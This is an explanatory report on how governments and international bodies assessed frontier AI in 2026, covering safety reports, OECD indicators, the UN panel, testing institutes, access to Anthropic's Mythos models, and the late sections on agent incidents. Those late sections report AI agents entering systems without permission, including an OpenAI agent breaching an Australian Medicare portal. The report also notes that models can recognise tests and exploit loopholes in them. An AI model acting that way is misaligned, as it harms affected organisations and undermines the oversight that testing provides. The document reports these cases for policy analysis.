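The faster rate looks closer to what happened. In May 2026, METR warned about horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that at least one model had come near that length. AISI estimated in February that horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. The projection seems to have been too slow because the writers used the long-run pace instead of the previous year's, which they had reported in October.

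The February report also stated that AI could not yet reliably automate long or complex tasks. By December, two OpenAI models could reliably carry out the long attack in AISI's Zero Energy test. The statement was by then badly out of date for people who defend computer networks, but it may still be true of most office work, because the test was a single task in a field where models are unusually strong.

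In February, Bengio and colleagues also wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", by which they meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Events tested this claim more severely. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government agency in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. The same month, 20 countries signed a statement about AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

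These cases do not clearly refute the February claim, because an agent that breaks into an agency is still under someone's control if its developer can shut it down. But the definition is too narrow to cover the kind of event that alarmed governments in September, in which an agent does something serious before anyone notices. The same report also warned that dangerous capabilities might go undetected before release because models were getting better at recognising tests and finding loopholes in them. This warning was more useful, and officials who heeded it would have been less surprised by the events of the summer.

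### Speed and consensus

The slow process behind the International AI Safety Report makes it hard to dismiss as the work of one country or company. The US Commerce Secretary, by contrast, used the American centre's evaluation of DeepSeek to warn against foreign AI. People from China, India, Europe and Africa reviewed the report, and its writers consulted experts who disagree in public. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread much as earlier technologies did. If both accept the report's description of what models do, a minister has some reason to trust it.

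This matters most to governments that cannot check for themselves. The UK can ask AISI what a new model can do and get an answer before the public does. Rwanda, Chile and the Philippines have nominees on the panel but no comparable institute with early access to the leading models. For them, a two-month-old summary that experts from rival countries have reviewed may be more useful than a new result from a company or foreign government whose motives they distrust.

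The Key Updates come out faster than the full reports but receive less scrutiny. Thirty civil-society organisations and 18 companies reviewed the second full report. The First Key Update lists 18 writers and five outside experts who commented, and the Second Key Update lists 13 writers and three experts. The advisory panel still gave technical feedback, and a short document on one subject needs fewer reviewers. Even so, fewer people had the chance to notice a weak study or an overconfident claim, and new findings are the most likely to be wrong because nobody has had time to replicate them.

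Bengio could add his note on o3 within weeks because he wrote it as chair, without another round of review. But the note rested on results that OpenAI had announced about its own unreleased model, and he acknowledged that there was no public information about how the model performed in the real world. A company announcement alone is normally weak evidence for a scientific report, so Bengio dated the note, put it under his own title and kept it apart from the findings that the other experts had reviewed. Readers could then tell which parts had been through the full process.

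## The OECD, the UN scientific panel and the network of national institutes

Bengio's report is one of several assessments that governments share. The OECD, which has 38 member countries, collects news of AI incidents, rates what AI can do and publishes companies' accounts of how they manage risk. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI. Nine countries and the EU belong to a network of institutes that tries to agree on testing methods. None of these bodies can order a developer to disclose anything or open a model for testing, so they rely mostly on what others publish or volunteer.

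### The OECD's incidents monitor

The OECD publishes its AI data on a website, the AI Policy Observatory. Much of this data describes countries, not models. *The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026) combines the Observatory's indicators with new ones to measure national AI capabilities and governments' progress in following the OECD's recommendation on AI. An official can use the index to see how a country is doing, but not to find out what a new model can do.

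The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD opened to the public in 2023, is more relevant to that question. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system has led to harm, and a hazard as an event in which one could plausibly have done so. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor takes its data from Event Registry, a commercial news database. Event Registry groups articles about the same event. An AI system then picks out the events that involve AI incidents or hazards and sorts them by country, sector, severity, type of harm and the people affected.

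The OECD gives inconsistent figures for how much news the monitor covers. Its methodology page gives more than 150,000 articles a day, but another post gives 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day. The OECD also changed its classification method in November 2024, so a rise or fall around that date may come from the new method.

Event Registry groups articles about the same event, so a hundred stories about one crash should count as one event. But whether an event enters the monitor still depends on press coverage. Journalists write more about AI when the public is interested in it, and more about famous companies than obscure ones. If a local newspaper closes, the incidents it would have reported may disappear from the count. The total can therefore rise because of more harm, more reporting or both.

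The same problem affects comparisons between types of harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD study, sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a larger share of coverage over time, while others have taken a smaller one or have risen and then faded. A theme's share can fall even when the number of incidents reported under it rises. Suppose the press reports 100 incidents in one year, 20 of them about privacy, and 250 the next, 25 of them about privacy. Privacy's share falls from 20% to 10%, although the number of privacy incidents rises by a quarter.

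The monitor does not need companies' consent, and it can pick up a news story quickly, but only after someone has told the press. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government agency in June 2026, but the prime minister did not announce it until September, and a database of news could hardly have recorded it before then. The delay is probably much shorter for deepfakes or faulty public services, where the victims can go to a journalist themselves.

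### How the OECD rates AI capabilities

On 3 June 2025 the OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators. The OECD has run the PISA tests of 15-year-olds for 25 years, and it wanted a similar way to compare AI with human abilities, one that officials could follow without understanding benchmarks. The indicators have nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and an AI system at level 5 could reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

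The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory, and at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects and robotic intelligence. All nine ratings are 2 or 3 partly because the experts who built the scales put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what it had not on the upper ones, which almost guaranteed a middling score.

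A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the experts looked for the highest level at which AI performed reliably. They used formal tests where these existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. The gaps were large in social interaction and creativity, which have few good tests. The rules for awarding a level are slightly inconsistent, because one chapter requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability at that level and another requires all of them.

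A single rating can also cover very different kinds of system. Creativity is rated at level 3 because of systems like AlphaZero, Google's 2017 game-playing program, while the experts put large language models, which power chatbots, at level 2. In problem solving, the top systems were older programs that follow explicit logical rules, for example to plan deliveries. An official interested in chatbots would need to read the commentary as well as the score.

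Problem solving is also the clearest example of a rating that quickly went out of date. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* put language models at level 1 on this scale because they were brittle and made things up. The experts had considered an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and thought these weaknesses remained. They fixed their ratings in November 2024, seven months before the OECD published them. OpenAI announced o3 that December, and the OECD left it to the next edition.

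*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that in 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and in the world finals of a university programming contest. It also reports that expert graders judged the best model's work equal to or better than a person's 47.6% of the time on a set of precisely specified office tasks from 44 occupations.

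These results make a level 1 rating hard to defend for language models, but they do not prove that AI had reached level 3. The OECD's scale ranks problems largely by how much interpretation they need. Level 1 problems are already stated precisely, level 2 problems use the normal concepts of a profession, and level 3 problems come in everyday language and may require an understanding of other people. Olympiad problems are extremely difficult but precisely stated, so a model could progress from school algebra to olympiad proofs without moving up the scale, which is a serious flaw in a tool for tracking frontier models.

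The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and the project's team told a European Commission forum that keeping the ratings current was one of its two priorities for the year. No new ratings seem to have appeared by early December 2026, when the old ones were just over two years old. Other work builds on them, including *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares AI's abilities with the requirements of different jobs. It finds that AI is closest to meeting the requirements of routine administrative work and furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve complex decisions and responsibility. If the "current" AI in the paper is that of November 2024, the gap for some jobs may already be much smaller.

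### Four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues use the same nine scales to describe how AI might develop by 2030. Their paper came out in February 2026 and takes in evidence up to October 2025. It has four scenarios:

- If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take people hours, but needs detailed instructions and checking.
- If progress slows, AI can handle well-defined tasks that take hours or days.
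- If progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals by itself.

Hobbs and colleagues regard all four as plausible and give no probabilities, because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own forecasts. This is reasonable, but it is little help to a finance ministry that has to choose one assumption for its budget.

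The stalled scenario is the easiest to check. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. They assume that AI's time horizon stops growing once it reaches twice its value at the time of writing. That means about four hours for software tasks, at a 50% success rate, but only three minutes for using an ordinary computer program. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so AI appears to have passed the scenario's level for software within about three months of publication. Progress could still stall at a higher level, or may have stalled in other fields.

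The paper's baseline is also out of date, which a reader could miss. For the stalled scenario, Hobbs and colleagues use the November 2024 ratings as the scores for 2030 and put the change "from 2025" at about zero. This assumes that AI was no more capable in 2025 than in 2024, although the same paper reports the olympiad results.

This paper and the International AI Safety Report reach similar conclusions, but not independently, because their writers helped each other. Hobbs and colleagues thank Bengio and five of the report's writers, and the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that the scenarios contributed to the report's 2026 edition.

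### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code, known as the Hiroshima code, has 11 actions. The OECD runs the code's reporting framework, which opened on 7 February 2025. Organisations use it to report how they identify risks, handle incidents and share information, and the Observatory publishes their answers.

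The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organisations. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the initial round. On 4 May 2026, *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the advocacy group CAIDP, still counted 25 organisations with published reports.

Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also telecommunications firms, consultancies and universities, so not all 25 reports came from frontier developers. According to the OECD's summary of the answers, published by Zawya as *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), many organisations said they were using more sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing (red-teaming) and AI-based tools.

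These descriptions of how a company works can show a smaller firm what the leaders do, and they give journalists and customers statements they can hold the company to. But a company can describe its adversarial testing at length without saying which attacks succeeded. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge and report at least once a year. The OECD may ask for more between reports. It cannot fine anyone for a misleading answer, whereas the European Commission can when a developer answers a formal request.

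Organisations also choose whether to answer. A company with good safety practices has more reason to publish them than one without, so the 25 reports probably make the industry's safety practices look better than they are.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized businesses. Its next analysis will draw on reports received by 1 September. Having more small firms take part would make the framework more representative of the AI industry but would add little information about frontier models, because training one costs far more than such firms can afford.

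### The UN scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Fudan University, the panel gathers scattered research into a shared base of facts, and governments discuss policy at the Dialogue.

After an open call for candidates, the UN Secretary-General proposed 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer. According to the United Nations, the members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government or company. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

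The United States voted against the appointments and argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The panel had not yet produced any findings, so the objection was to the UN's role in AI. UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's work as "scientific rather than regulatory", which answers part of the objection. The panel makes no rules. It can consult experts, but it has no power to demand information, so developers may ignore its questions. Still, the American worry has some basis, because the UN wants governments to act on the panel's work. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he presented the panel's first report.

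That first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July 2026, within five months of the appointments. The panel had little time to do more than review existing studies. Its report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights, the environment and child safety. Bengio's second safety report was narrower, concentrating on risks from frontier AI. According to the research institute IISD, the UN report's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

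Governments received the findings at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Mila, the co-chairs presented the report as a common baseline for every government, including those of countries that develop little AI themselves. This reach is the panel's best claim to usefulness, since every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, while only nine countries and the EU belong to the network of testing institutes. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Until then, governments that rely on the panel will have a report that predates the agent break-ins of July 2026.

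### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where many of the leading open-weight developers are based, is not a member. The United States opposes the UN panel but has stayed in the network, perhaps because the network discusses measurement and leaves policy to governments.

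In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the dropped word, which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities. The name describes the network's work quite well, since that work had concerned testing methods from the beginning. AISI became the network's coordinator.

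In the first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that they used three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Their experts met weekly and recorded every choice about settings and instructions. The institutes also ran the tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to learn how to make such tools work together.

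Small choices in how a test is run can change a model's score. One setting, called temperature, controls how random the model's answers are; at zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Another setting limits the length of an answer. Suppose a model would get 90% of questions right, but the limit cuts off a tenth of its answers before it reaches a result. If those answers would have been right as often as the rest, its score falls to 81%. Two governments could then disagree about a model's ability only because they used different limits. The three institutes could compare notes to find out which differences in their results came from their methods.

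A later exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The United States is not on that list. The testers put translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages and had both people and an AI system judge the answers. Safeguards varied between languages and types of harm, and the AI judge was not equally reliable in every language. Countries where English is not the main language therefore have good reason to run their own tests and to have people check the marking.

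The network has since turned some of this experience into guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. According to the AI Security Institute, members met again in Seoul in 2026 to discuss the latest work on evaluation. Common methods would let one government trust another's results without repeating the test, which would help countries with small institutes most. But the network's joint exercises have used models that developers had already released, so they could not give governments advance notice of a new capability.

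### What they can learn about an unreleased model

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it uses only internally can break into well-defended networks. The OECD's incidents monitor would record nothing unless the model caused or nearly caused harm and the press reported it. The OECD's experts would have no public test result to rate. The developer might mention in its next Hiroshima report that it tests for hacking skills, without giving the result. The UN panel could discuss the capability only after someone had published evidence of it.

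Some members of the network might know about unreleased models, because AISI and its American counterpart test them and AISI passes findings to foreign partners. But membership does not entitle Kenya or Australia to see those findings, and companies might give AISI less access if they expected ten governments to read the results.

These bodies are therefore poor at giving early warning about frontier models. They are better at slower work, such as recording widespread harms, comparing countries or checking whether a test means the same thing in Korean as in English. When evidence is published, any government, including one that distrusts the United States or Britain, can look up the source and judge it for itself.

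The UN panel and the OECD's experts both rely on benchmark results and studies from universities, companies, METR and the national institutes, so the quality of their evidence depends on what others are willing to publish. If a developer stops publishing its test results, both assessments lose the same evidence, and agreement between them will not reveal the gap. When officials told the American testing centre to stop publishing in June 2026, governments elsewhere lost a public source of independent measurements of frontier models.

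## Claude Mythos in 2026: which governments got access, and when

Claude Mythos is a family of AI models from Anthropic that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released the first, Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations in April 2026, followed by Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. The public could not use any of them, so a government that wanted to test one needed Anthropic's permission and, from June, also needed the US government not to object. The UK tested Mythos within a week of its announcement, while the EU waited five months.

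### A test within a week

Mythos first became public in late March, when Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft blog post about it. On 7 April the company announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic claimed that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. One of them, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

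An Anthropic official quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) said the company had briefed senior US officials, including staff at CISA and CAISI, on the model's use in both attack and defence before any external release. The official's account gives no date. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* it was unclear whether officials had accepted. Relations between the company and the government were poor at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

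The AI Security Institute (AISI) had published its own results by 14 April, within seven days of the announcement, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed them on his blog. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

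Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing power, so the test may understate its ability. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

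British ministers acted on the results at once. On 15 April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, warned business leaders in an open letter that new models could do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The government's press release cited AISI's findings on Mythos (Wired-Gov, 2026, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*). Outsiders can seldom trace a government test through to a public action like this. The action was modest, though, because companies were free to ignore the letter's advice.

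Authorities in the rest of Europe could not test Claude Mythos and had to rely on what Anthropic and AISI chose to publish. Germany's cybersecurity agency was in contact with Anthropic but could not test the model either.

### The American restrictions

The US government had known about Mythos for longer but was slower to respond in public. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the risks from models like Mythos. By early May the administration was considering having the Pentagon test the safety of AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). CAISI's new testing agreements followed on 5 May and Trump's executive order on 2 June.

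Foreign access was still growing on the day of the order, when Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the decision followed several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. A week later, on 9 June, the company released Mythos 5 to selected partners, along with a more heavily safeguarded model called Fable 5.

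At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both new models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail, but the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the models' protections. The directive did not cover Mythos Preview.

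CAISI tested Mythos 5 only days before the ban, but the model was only three days old when the directive arrived, so CAISI may well have tested it before or around its release. It remains unclear whether CAISI tested Mythos Preview in the spring. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

The government relaxed the ban in stages (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). On 26 June it allowed a select group of American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide from 1 July. Anthropic began discussing with officials how to restore foreign users' access to Mythos.

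Some of those users did not regain access quickly. In August CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. If those sources were right, foreign governments still needed American approval after the legal ban had ended.

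### ENISA's five-month wait

The EU had been asking for access since the spring. OpenAI offered it access to a model in May, while the Commission was still talking to Anthropic. In late May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed to let its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, use Mythos, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. Chatham House dates the offer to early June. Either way, the American directive overtook it within weeks.

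On 10 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, the model it had negotiated for, and was testing it. Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier, but ENISA did not get access to it.

The American ban explains only part of the delay. More than 100 days passed between Anthropic's offer and the confirmation, and the directive was in force for 18 of them. Another 72 days passed after the government lifted it. During the summer, Anthropic and the EU were still arguing about the type and scope of ENISA's access, and it was unsettled whether foreign institutions could use Mythos at all. Public accounts do not show how much of the delay was due to Anthropic, the Commission or the White House.

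ENISA got access to OpenAI's model much faster. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by 11 September the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra, about a week after OpenAI had begun to release it. An EU agency could therefore get a leading American model quickly if the developer and the US government were both willing.

### Britain loses its early access

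AISI's early access had continued into the summer. Transformer noticed that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities AISI had found. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, AISI had not been able to test it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and reported that comparable American organisations had received it.

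Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in AISI's access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic said the same in its announcement, and added that it was working with the US government to give access to more partners in the United States and abroad. These statements showed that AISI had not been singled out, but not whether Anthropic or the US government had decided to limit access.

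On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected the request with three models that the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI could presumably use a model like any other customer once it was on sale, but it stood to lose the chance to find problems before release, and perhaps access to versions with weaker safeguards.

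The White House argued that it needed to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. A senior official told Politico that the US came first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The security argument has some merit, because a government may want to repair its own networks before more people have a tool that can break into them. But AISI had been reporting flaws to the companies, so delaying its work would also delay repairs to the models. Chatham House had made a similar objection in July, warning that keeping out foreign safety institutes weakened the evidence available in a crisis.

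The claim about past policy is harder to judge. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, which would fit the policy only if American testers had finished first. CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, so outsiders could not check whether they had.

The British government avoided a quarrel, saying that AISI was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic. It said of AI risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Business Standard reported that officials played down the likely effect. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had met Trump in New York on 22 September and spent the week proposing a leading role for AISI in international AI safety.

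Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, had expected something like this. He thought the US government increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset, and might see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any UK strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to Narayan's lobbying, but he attributed it to a summit with King Charles III where ministers had talked to technology executives. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said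 Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for the results it published on 1 December, so OpenAI has resumed sharing its models. It is still unclear whether AISI has ever tested Mythos 5.1.

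### The delays in days

| Government | Knew about Mythos | Could test it | First public action |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Before 7 April | Mythos 5 by about 9 June; Preview unclear | Executive order, 2 June |
| United Kingdom | 7 April at the latest | Preview by 14 April | Letter to businesses, 15 April |
| European Union | 7 April at the latest | Mythos 5 by 10 September | None known to rest on ENISA's tests |

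The UK had tested Mythos within seven days of its announcement. The EU waited up to 156 days for access to any Mythos model, and up to 93 days after the release of Mythos 5 for access to that one. If the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow about 1.6-fold in 93 days. For Mythos 5.1, it was the UK that had to wait, for at least the 41 days between the model's release and Narayan's announcement.

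The British letter came eight days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. AISI must have known its results before it published them, so it is unclear exactly how long Britain took to act on them, but it was probably about a week. The US government took at least 56 days from its first briefing to issue the executive order. It acted much faster on Mythos 5, which it blocked three days after release.

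These figures are not a fair ranking of the governments, because ministers can send a letter much more easily than a president can get rival agencies to agree on an executive order. Britain also took longer over harder tasks. In October, six months after the letter, Narayan announced a task force to protect government systems from AI attacks. Two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in those systems, and officials were still trying to repair such flaws faster.

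The EU was slow to act even after ENISA had access. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), published on 11 November, 62 days after the Commission confirmed the access, reported that the agency's yearly assessment kept the threat level at "substantial". It said the rating did not yet take account of AI because ENISA was still studying its effects. The rating covered the two years to July 2026, so ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 came too late to be included.

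An earlier test might not have made Europe much safer. In a separate ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage other organisations' IT systems took more than three months to install critical security updates on critical systems. If ENISA had tested Mythos in April and published a warning the same week, many of those systems would still have been open to attack in July.

### Permission, jurisdiction and law

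Voluntary access worked very well for Britain in April and poorly in September, although AISI's skills and its agreements with the companies had not obviously changed. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute which depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law could require testing for models on sale in Britain. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations and had no British sales to lose.

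The US government could control Mythos because Anthropic is an American company. The US had no law requiring tests of frontier models, but the government could use export controls, and when it did, Anthropic switched off two models almost at once. Export controls are much better suited to stopping access to a model than to learning about it. The government already had Anthropic's briefings and could test the models by agreement, but the technical findings seem to have mattered little when it acted.

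ENISA got access through negotiation, even though the EU has the strongest legal right to inspect models. The Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act for 39 days when it confirmed the access, which Regnier attributed to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Its new enforcement powers may have strengthened its position in the talks, but no public evidence shows this. The powers would be harder to use for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not put on the EU market.

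The Mythos case is unusual, so it is a poor guide to what will happen with other models. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which may have made American officials less willing to trust its choice of foreign partners. Most frontier models go on public sale, after which any government can test them. Mythos may also have received more attention than its abilities deserved. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and launched without catastrophe.

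According to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, said in October that a company may call its model dangerous as a form of marketing. She argued that a company that really believes its model is dangerous should not put it on the market. An independent test would help her distinguish marketing from real danger, which is a good reason for the EU to want early access.

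By December some European governments wanted more than case-by-case access. EU digital ministers called for an international agreement on AI safety at a meeting around the start of the month, and Hungary had proposed a law placing independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. These evaluators would see a model like Mythos long before it was announced. But the EU has very few frontier laboratories, so the proposal would need American agreement to reach the most important companies.

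## The agent incidents of 2026: when governments were told

A government that tests a model before release can learn what the model can do, but not what it does during training. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during training or tests. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell anyone in the Australian government. This is the best-documented case, because the government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

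### Australia, from June to October

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

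After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched its records for similar behaviour and only then noticed the Medicare breach. It had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents given to parliament. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not mention the breach. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, and a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October.

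| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From access to discovery | 18 June to 12 August | 55 |
| From discovery to notice | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From notice to public disclosure | 10 to 23 September | 13 |
| From public disclosure to hearing | 23 September to 6 October | 13 |

OpenAI may have found the breach some days before 12 August, in which case it waited longer than 29 days to report it.

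The news then moved slowly inside the government. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, about 35 hours after it arrived. Its staff spent the next two working days confirming the weakness was real. On 15 September they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. On 17 September, after her advisers had heard about the breach, the minister responsible for Services Australia, Katy Gallagher, asked for an urgent meeting. The prime minister's office found out on 19 September, nine days after the email.

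Australia's AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026, also found out about the breach on 19 September. One of Gallagher's staff had asked Services Australia whether it had involved the institute, and suggested doing so "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency replied that it had concentrated on verifying and containing the breach. Its technicians could close a portal without the institute's help, but the institute was better placed to judge whether other agents might behave the same way.

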